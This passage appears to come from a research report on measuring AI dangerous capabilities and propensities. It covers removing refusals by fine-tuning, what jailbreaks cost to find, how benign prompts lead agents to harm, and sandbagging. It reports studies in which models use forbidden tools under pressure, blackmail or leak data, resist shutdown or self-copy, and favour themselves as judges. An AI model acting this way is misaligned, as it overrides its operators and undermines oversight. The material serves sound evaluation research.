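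OpenAI used human-bounding elicitation before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with open weights, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how frequently the model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence about a version that someone else has retrained.

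The team continued the model's reinforcement learning. One stage rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a file to retrieve a hidden string.

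The training made a large difference in biology. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. The researchers also compared it with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological danger. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others.

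The training barely helped in cybersecurity, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks and so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on five simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system.

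OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the biological danger from existing open models, and the results contributed to its decision to go ahead. The comparison probably overstates the added danger, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open models and so underestimated how dangerous those models could be. The estimate of the model's own maximum capability is less reliable because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. Nobody can recall the weights after release, so attackers also benefit from every elicitation method published later. The Redwood Research post doubts that a developer could ever find a substitute for the whole machine learning research community. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that testing has to come before release when the developer will have no control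 afterwards.

### What failed attempts can show

A single verified success proves that a model has a capability, but even many failures don't prove that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in the original test. Other researchers then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A thousand failures under the original setup would have shown that the success rate under that setup was very low, but they would not have limited how high the rate could be with the new scaffold.

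A success needs checking, since the model may have memorised the solution, made a lucky guess or exploited a fault in the test. In one analysis, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it solves the task in at least two independent attempts.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a more able model can behave exactly as a less able one would. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the extreme case. The GPT-4 Turbo example shows that a poor scaffold can also hide an ability, without any deception.

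For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, because otherwise an attacker may later succeed where the evaluators failed. They think evaluators could meet this condition in principle, but that current evaluations don't meet it and very probably overlook some routes to harm or fail to elicit the model's full capabilities. A state with large resources might search more thoroughly than any test team. If the weights are public, attackers have essentially the same access as the evaluators.

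Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators can have advantages over the public. Evaluators can use and fine-tune a helpful-only model, while the public gets only a monitored service. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and the paper cites experts who believe that determined states could already do so.

Evaluators also don't need to find everything a model could do, only what human attackers could get out of it. Amateurs are easier to outperform at this than states, and a state might find it simpler to pursue its aims without eliciting anything from a model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for systems that don't greatly exceed human ability, but add that a state might invest heavily if a system offered new capabilities or large savings. The Redwood Research post also argues that a developer can repeat its tests as elicitation methods improve. This works as long as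 the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can respond to what it finds.

Given these replies, evaluators can realistically aim for human-bounding elicitation for guarded models and weaker attackers. For harm that a model initiates itself, they would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim to have done so.

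Developers' own rules do not always consider how their elicitation methods compare with what attackers might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on this point. The framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as elicitation methods, but did not connect them to the effort attackers might make.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks developers to publish each capability result as a lower bound, with the elicitation conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, likewise argues that a capability claim without those conditions applies only to one test setup.

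Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and to stop development if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. They also hold that nobody can currently justify a claim to have elicited the full capabilities of an autonomous system, so a strict version of their rule could halt work on advanced models even if no test had found anything dangerous. METR's guidelines ask testers only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, which is easier to check because another team can try to do so.

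## Measuring how much effort it takes to get the behaviour

Testers evaluating misuse risk have reason to report how much effort elicitation took as well as the score, because an attacker has to make a similar effort before the model is useful.

Part of this effort goes into overcoming resistance, which comes from refusals and filters. The rest goes into overcoming latency. An ability is latent when the model has it and complies with requests to use it, but a good result still takes skill, tools or many tries. Testers can separate the two by giving the same people both a helpful-only version and the public version. Suppose the expert who spent 40 hours on model B in the invented example would have needed five hours with a helpful-only version. The safeguards would then account for the other 35 hours, and a thief who stole the weights and trained away the refusals would need only five.

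### What novices get from a model that complies

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of how much novices can get out of a compliant model. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, steps that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous biology, so resistance to requests had little effect on the results.

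Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a doubling of the odds of success would have reached statistical significance only about 36% of the time.

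Their other measures suggest some benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of that group completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a model raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling.

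Latency is only one possible reason so few people with models finished. The models may not have known the answers, or the participants may have known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. Some of the usage data suggest latency. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, so many people probably got less help than they could have. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. In AISI's own laboratory studies, by contrast, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, though AISI has published few details of these studies.

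There is also good evidence that the models were often wrong. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but frequently recommended the wrong DNA fragments and reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent bad advice, but they found that models from 2026 advise more accurately.

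To that extent, the abilities of mid-2025 models limited the trial's results, and better prompting might not have helped much. Those abilities change with each new model, so the 5.2% is a poor guide to what novices could achieve now. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

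Latent ability is easier to isolate in work on a computer, because the model can take the same test alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models often did better alone. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices drew out only part of the models' ability, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

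The pattern had exceptions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Comparisons across model generations can also exaggerate latency. Hindustan Times compares the novices' 28% on a virology test with 55% to 61% for the latest models alone, but the novices had used older models, so some of that gap is due to progress in the models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from software that classified what participants wrote, and participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. The questions were also dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful purposes, and a model may answer them more readily than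 an openly malicious request.

Tests that stop at a written plan avoid the cost of a laboratory, but they leave out much of the difficulty. AISI found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The scoring guide listed 14 things that a workable protocol should contain, and the Beam group scored lower.

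A low score of this kind could result from refusals, latent capability that the test didn't elicit, or lack of knowledge, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. Nobody tried the plans in practice. Reflection is running laboratory trials for more capable models, but they are at an early stage.

### Resistance in expert hours

AISI measures resistance by timing its experts as they look for a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as strong if the jailbroken model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

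AISI's 40-fold difference comes from a single test of each model. With the earlier model, the expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. With the later one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The ratio therefore compares the time needed to look up a method with the time needed to invent one. It shows that the later model is better protected against people who rely on public methods, but not how long an expert would have needed to jailbreak the earlier model without one. Davies, who presented the same two results, called expert time "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

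Even so, the differences in hours are often too large to be noise. Davies gave figures of about 30 minutes and five hours for recent models from different providers, and in one of his examples there was a similar gap between types of request to a single model. AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models could be broken about as quickly as those on the least defended closed models. An attacker can choose among all of these models, so he needs only as much effort as the easiest sufficiently capable one requires.

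The weak correlation Davies reported between capability and resistance comes from a public competition in which people attacked models in a range of situations. More capable models were slightly more resistant. Davies attributes the 40-fold jump, by contrast, to companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers. The competition data record how often attacks succeeded, not how long they took, so they are only indirect evidence of how many hours an expert would need.

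AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or beyond a novice's understanding. The seven hours measure only resistance. A novice with the finished jailbreak would still face any remaining latency, such as the trouble Hong's participants had with a model that complied. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, so over a hundred requests, seven hours comes to about four minutes each.

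### Money, queries and computation

Expert time is scarce, and two experts may work at very different speeds. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its testers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2026 they found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

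They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard can give only a minimum cost for these models. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330, at 95% confidence. The minimum cost applies only to this search method. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, describing them as powerful but often more expensive. The prices also assume that the attacker already has the toolkit.

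Effort can also be measured in queries. An attacker can rent more computing power, but each query to a commercial model uses up a quota and may alert the provider, who can suspend the account. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 11 attack methods by how many queries each made to the target model. It measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output under a stated procedure and budget. An attempt here includes all the queries made for one request.

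The ranking of methods depended on how many calls were allowed. Against one small open model, one method succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for another. Within 100 calls, the second method was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%. Success rates reported without the call limit could therefore support either ranking. He and colleagues also found that attackers can use less of one resource by using more of another. The method that needed the fewest calls to the target model, 3.9 on average, relied heavily on a second model to prepare them.

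Measuring computation puts all of this work on one scale. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) add up the arithmetic operations performed by the target, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges the result. They borrow the idea from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computational effort needed to break it. For each attack method, they plot the success rate against the average computation used per request, which gives a version of the curve R(c) with c measured in operations. From this curve they read off the computation at which attacks succeed half the time.

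Measuring effort is most clearly useful when methods have the same success rate. Three methods all reached 100% success against an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had any safety training, but they took about 9, 11 and 59 trillion operations to reach 50%. Only the method that needs the fewest operations matters to an attacker who is free to choose.

More training did not always increase the computation an attack needed. In the same family of models, the least demanding method needed about 52 trillion operations after the first stage of instruction training and only 26 trillion after the last. For another model, two of the methods needed more computation to break a version with dedicated safety training than to break the original. The third method had not reached 50% against the original within ten steps, but it did against the safety-trained version. Within a single model, the computation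 needed also differed by up to about five times between categories of harm.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models, and even their most computationally intensive method took only about one to three minutes on a single graphics processor per request. That would not deter anyone with a harmful plan, and an attacker is more likely to be limited by skill, patience or accounts. For closed models, as He and colleagues note, outsiders can only estimate how much computation each answer uses. Measuring computation is useful for comparing defences in a laboratory, but it is a poor guide to who could carry out an attack.

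### Equal success rates, unequal costs

Suppose testers give two hypothetical models, E and F, 100 harmful requests. They try each request up to ten times on each model and stop at the first success.

| Requests answered by | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Try 2 | 80 | 0 |
| Try 7 | 80 | 0 |
| Try 8 | 80 | 20 |
| Try 9 | 80 | 40 |
| Try 10 | 80 | 80 |

Both models have an attack success rate of 80%. The number of tries, including those spent on the 20 requests that never succeed, is

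E: 60 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 10 = 300

F: 20 × 8 + 20 × 9 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 10 = 940.

That is 3.75 tries per success for E and 11.75 for F. If each try costs $2, a successful answer costs $7.50 from E and $23.50 from F. The gap is wider for an attacker who is satisfied with answers to half the requests. E's success rate passes 50% on the first try, while F's passes it only on the tenth, after an average of 9.4 tries per request. If the testers had stopped at five tries, they would have reported success rates of 80% for E and 0% for F.

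*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) analyses such records with the statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses. If a patient is still well when a study ends, the analysis records that any relapse would come later, not that the patient is cured. In the same way, the 20 requests that fail ten times count as needing more than ten tries.

They summarise the speed of success by adding up the share of requests that have succeeded by each try:

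RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10),

where D(s) is the share answered by try s, and RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Here E scores 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.8 and F scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4, out of a possible 10. Talokar and colleagues recommend the measure for exactly this situation, in which final success rates are similar and the effort behind them is not.

The same approach shows whether further tries would be worthwhile. The hazard is the chance that the next try succeeds, given that all earlier tries failed. For F it rises from 20% on the eighth try to 67% on the tenth, so the testers probably stopped too soon. For E it is zero from the third try onwards, which suggests that the last 20 requests are much harder.

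Talokar and colleagues counted each strategy as one try. An automated attacker pursued each strategy over up to ten turns of conversation with an AI agent, and the researchers graded how much of each harmful task the agent carried out. One open model scored 35% when it received the request in a single prompt, 68% when the attacker had up to five strategies and 73% with up to ten. The researchers also compared hazards for attacks in seven languages and found that using less common languages did not consistently make success easier. No run went beyond ten strategies, so the results don't show what score a more persistent attacker would reach.

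### Harm that nobody asks for

People can also set off a harmful action without meaning to. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent weakened the login settings for the whole computer. In such cases, elicitation difficulty is the effort needed to find an ordinary instruction that leads to harm.

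Jones and colleagues built a program called AutoElicit to run this search on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop much as a person would. Starting from a harmless task, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and makes a small change to the instruction. The agent carries out the altered task, a second model checks the record for harm, and the program rewords the instruction and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Other checks reject any wording that asks for the harm or that no real user would write. The definition of harm excludes simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button.

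To show that the changes in wording caused the harm, the researchers ran each original task five times and, for the main results, kept only tasks in which they observed no harm. AutoElicit got Claude 4.5 Haiku to do harm from up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and up to 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed rewording beyond the first attempt. The wordings that worked often left out a limit that a careful person would have assumed. For example, a vague request to clean up files could lead the agent to delete far too much.

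Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. Five harmless runs of a task are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true harm rate as high as 45%, so a baseline of 0% does not mean that the original wording was safe. Human reviewers upheld 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked. If the same share held for all the harmful cases, the 72.5% figure would fall to about 58%. That would still be a large effect, and the need for repeated rewording makes it unlikely that chance explains most of it.

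The percentages measure how often a deliberate search succeeded, not how often users encounter the harm. The effort needed to find the behaviour also offers less protection here than it does against misuse. An attacker may give up before the tenth round, but a large population of users is always trying different wordings, and one of them may hit on a harmful instruction by accident.

### How far a measured cost can be trusted

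A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to get the behaviour, because someone equally skilled might have managed it with less. Failed attacks do not give a lower bound. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had found attack success rates near zero.

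The bound does not apply to people with less skill. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop a jailbreak like the one that took seven hours. The *AI Security Leaderboard* measured a related gap. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 when experts chose the techniques. At those rates, someone choosing at random would need to try about 16 combinations on average to find one that works, and an expert would need between one and two. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 1.8% for random combinations and 46% for those chosen by experts.

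Skill matters less once someone shares a method, as in AISI's ten-minute result. A method can also work on models that its inventor never tried. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that had led two Claude models to do harm and ran each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. A model that has never been attacked may therefore already be vulnerable to methods developed on other models.

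The effort needed can rise again when a developer fixes a weakness, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, though the newer model had about as many, or more, in the other four areas. Attackers also learn, and Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress over two years of testing. A figure for elicitation difficulty therefore needs a date as well as a description of the searcher, because a test that used last year's methods may overstate the effort an attacker needs today.

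## Measuring what a model does when nobody pushes it

A red-teamer who gets a model to help with an attack learns that the model can be made to do it and roughly how much effort that takes. He learns almost nothing about how often a model attacks someone without being asked, as model D in the invented example does in about one in a thousand ordinary sessions. To measure that, testers have to stop trying to elicit the behaviour and record what the model does in such sessions.

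Watching ordinary sessions is slow when the behaviour is rare. A tester who watched a thousand sessions of D would have a 37% chance of seeing no attack. Testers therefore build situations in which a harmful action is more likely and count how often the model takes it.

A test of propensity has to leave the model a real choice. If the instructions ask for harm, the test measures compliance, and if every harmless option is blocked, it measures what the model does when cornered. The harmful action must also be within the model's power, since a model that can't carry it out will score zero whatever its tendencies. The situation also has to resemble actual use closely enough for the result to apply there. These requirements conflict, because the more temptation testers add to see the behaviour at all, the less the situation resembles ordinary use.

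### Leaving the model a real choice

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives the model simulated tools that do the dangerous work for it, so that its own ability to do that work doesn't affect the result. In one cybersecurity task, an agent needs access to some system logs. It has a safe tool for this and a second tool that forcibly escalates the agent's privileges. The agent's instructions name the second tool, describe the damage it would do and forbid its use. The benchmark has 979 such scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. Running each one under six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

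The pressure comes in up to twelve messages of rising urgency. In the version about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders range from automated notification systems to board members. Other versions threaten financial losses, cut the agent's computing resources, hint that the company will replace the agent, offer it more power or suggest that nobody is checking its work. A run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or there are no messages left. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the forbidden tool at any point.

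| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between columns are more interesting. For the last column, Sehwag and colleagues kept the warning about the forbidden tool's consequences and changed only its name, for instance replacing a name that mentioned forced privilege escalation with one that mentioned direct log access. o3 then used the tool almost four times as often. Some of the restraint in the middle column therefore depended on an alarming name, which a dangerous command in a real system may not have.

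The averages also combine subjects with very different rates. Under full pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of biology tasks and 21.2% of self-proliferation tasks.

How freely the agent chose is debatable. Sehwag and colleagues describe the two tools as equally able to finish the task, and the agent's instructions say the same, but the safe tool always returns an error, so only the forbidden tool can complete the task. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the safe tool, so it has no reason to try to fix it. It can still give up, which is the right response, but the test then continues with the next message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the pressure levels but still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of tasks.

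The full-pressure score is therefore the share of tasks in which a model eventually makes a forbidden call when the safe method is broken and pressure messages keep coming, over as many as 156 turns. That makes it partly a measure of elicitation difficulty, with effort measured by the number of messages. In the tasks where the models made a forbidden call, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at around the first message on average, and GPT-4o at about the sixth. More than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came directly after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages caused them.

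The no-pressure score of 18.6% is closer to a measure of propensity because nobody is pushing the model. But it comes from tasks where the safe tool has failed and a forbidden one is available. Nobody knows how often agents meet this situation at work, so the score can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

### Who writes the situations

A fixed set of scenarios becomes less useful once it leaks into training data or models become too capable for it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that writes new scenarios on demand. A researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, if available, some example transcripts. A language model works out what the behaviour would look like, invents scenarios, then plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls. A judge model rates each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour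 appeared. The main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, resisting shutdown or replacement, favouring itself when asked to act as a neutral judge, and sabotaging a long task. They did three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in total. The sabotage results measure ability rather than propensity, although the published chart presents all four behaviours as propensities. The model is instructed to carry out the sabotage, and in the definition they gave Bloom, they wrote that they wanted to know about the model's ability, not its motivation.

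The true rate of these behaviours is unknown, so the researchers tested Bloom on models they had instructed to show one of ten odd habits, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects. The judge did not see those instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the normal one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model already showed about as often. Scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, though the researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions partly in response to Opus 4.1's mistakes.

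Bloom is less dependable for exact rates and rankings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how strongly they favoured themselves, then changed one setting at a time to see whether the ranking held. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement among them. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It fell to 0.38, a level that chance could explain, when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three is much less certain.

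The rates themselves also depended on the settings. Adding one example transcript raised them, while multi-turn conversations tended to lower them because the model could reverse its first choice. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason also reduced its bias, mostly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry. Gupta and colleagues ask users to report any Bloom rate with the settings that produced it.

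A Bloom rate is the share of model-written scenarios in which the behaviour appears. The scenarios are designed to bring it out, and a simulated user keeps trying until it appears or the turns run out. The rate can show whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the last under the same settings, but it doesn't estimate how often users will see the behaviour. When the researchers repeated individual scenarios five times, some consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently failed to, while in the rest small differences could change the outcome. A rate of 30% might come from a model that misbehaves unpredictably, or from one that misbehaves every time in three scenarios out of ten.

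### Too little and too much of a tendency

Because scores of this kind change with the mix of scenarios, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* tries to estimate something that belongs to the model and would carry over to new tasks. It starts from the usual statistical model of ability, in which the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the probability of success never falls as ability increases.

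More of a tendency often does hurt. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10. To succeed, a model's risk aversion has to lie inside a band, which the paper describes with two curves multiplied together:

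P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle. The paper calls this a bi-logistic model because σ is the logistic function. In its gamble example, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the paper's adjustment for the width of the band and a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 does so about 4% of the time.

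If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears and the formula reduces to the one for ability. Similarly, only one limit matters for the most dangerous behaviours, and the band adds nothing, because a model can't have too little tendency to attack strangers' networks. The band is more useful where caution can also cause failure. For example, an agent can destroy data by deleting files too readily, or fail to clear a full disk because it never deletes anything.

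To estimate θ, the researchers wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of their four tendencies, keeping them easy so that lack of ability would rarely decide the answer. They also instructed the models to lean one way or the other, on a scale from −3 to +3, and checked whether the estimates followed the instructions. The correlation was 0.9 or higher in most cases, but only 0.60 for GPT-4o on introversion.

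They then trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right. Its score is the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5. One test used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, so a model's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge should matter. For models instructed to be neutral, the classifier's average score was 0.673 using 18 measures of the abilities each question demands, and 0.689 when information about that tendency was added.

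On six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and the LSAT, adding propensities made no detectable difference (+0.0015) when the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. On the harder task of predicting results for a benchmark the classifier hadn't seen, adding propensities raised the score slightly, by 0.019, and 10 of 12 models showed a gain. None of these tests involves serious harm.

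The October 2026 battery from Romero and colleagues extends the method to 28 tendencies, with 8,376 multiple-choice items set in high-risk contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. GPT-4o wrote the items and recorded an intended band for each. GPT-5.1 then used the scoring guide to set its own bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%. For psychopathy, only 6.2% matched exactly.

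This check shows how consistently two language models read the same guide. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate the tendencies of any AI system, and they leave agents to future research.

### Answers on paper and actions with tools

In each of the battery's items, a model chooses an option in a described situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that such choices poorly predict what the model will do as an agent. In one existing test, a model imagines being a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Almost any model can pick the right answer, whatever it would do with real responsibilities.

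The paper also compares two versions of a more serious case. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then answers whether it would. An agent inside a company would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, and an email celebrating the new model due the next day. It would have to notice that the email concerned its own replacement, think of copying itself without any suggestion, and then carry out the steps. A model answering the questionnaire does none of this and only chooses between two answers.

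A questionnaire could overstate an agent's harmful behaviour, because the agent might never think of the action that the questionnaire spells out. It could also understate it, because the agent might drift into an action that it would have rejected if someone had described it plainly. The paper's title states the conclusion more firmly than the text, which calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether answers generalise to agents.

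In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, and in more than 99% of cases the models said they were not. Under pressure, the same models used those tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of tasks. An evaluator who relied on the models' answers would have missed nearly all of this forbidden tool use. However, the question was about permission, and a model might predict its own violations better if asked what it would do.

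### Whether a contrived situation is evidence about ordinary use

Testing models in simulated workplaces instead of with questionnaires still leaves it unclear how far the results apply, because testers decide what happens in the workplace. *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic in June 2025) put models into a few simulated companies where the models' goals conflicted with those of the people deploying them, and tested whether the models would resort to blackmail, leaks of confidential information or other harm.

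In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit the study with founding this line of research, but they describe its three scenarios as "highly synthetic and contrived" and object to its use of immediate time pressure. If a model blackmails someone after testers give it compromising information, threaten its goals and put it under time pressure, this shows that testers can elicit blackmail, but not that the model is likely to blackmail anyone when a company uses it to handle email.

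One reply is that a test without temptation would miss weaknesses that matter later. Sehwag and colleagues defend their own pressure messages this way, noting that people also tend to avoid doing harm until they face acute stress or strong incentives. A company that gives agents wide access to its email can't rule out that one will someday face a conflict like those in the study. This is a good reason to run such tests and fix what they reveal, but the percentage of runs with blackmail still isn't a rate for ordinary use, and the objection holds against anyone who reads it as one.

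*AM-BENCH* tries to use more ordinary situations and find out which parts of them matter. It borrows from criminology the idea that fraud requires pressure, opportunity and a way to justify the act. Its 35 scenarios combine five kinds of threat, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of access to data, with seven industries, including finance and healthcare. The agent gets two or three simple office tasks and comes across both the threat and an opportunity for misconduct in its emails and tools. No message points them out or adds urgency. Each model went through every scenario 25 times, for 875 runs per model. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The percentages below show the share of runs in which a judge model found misconduct, for five of the ten models tested.

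| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

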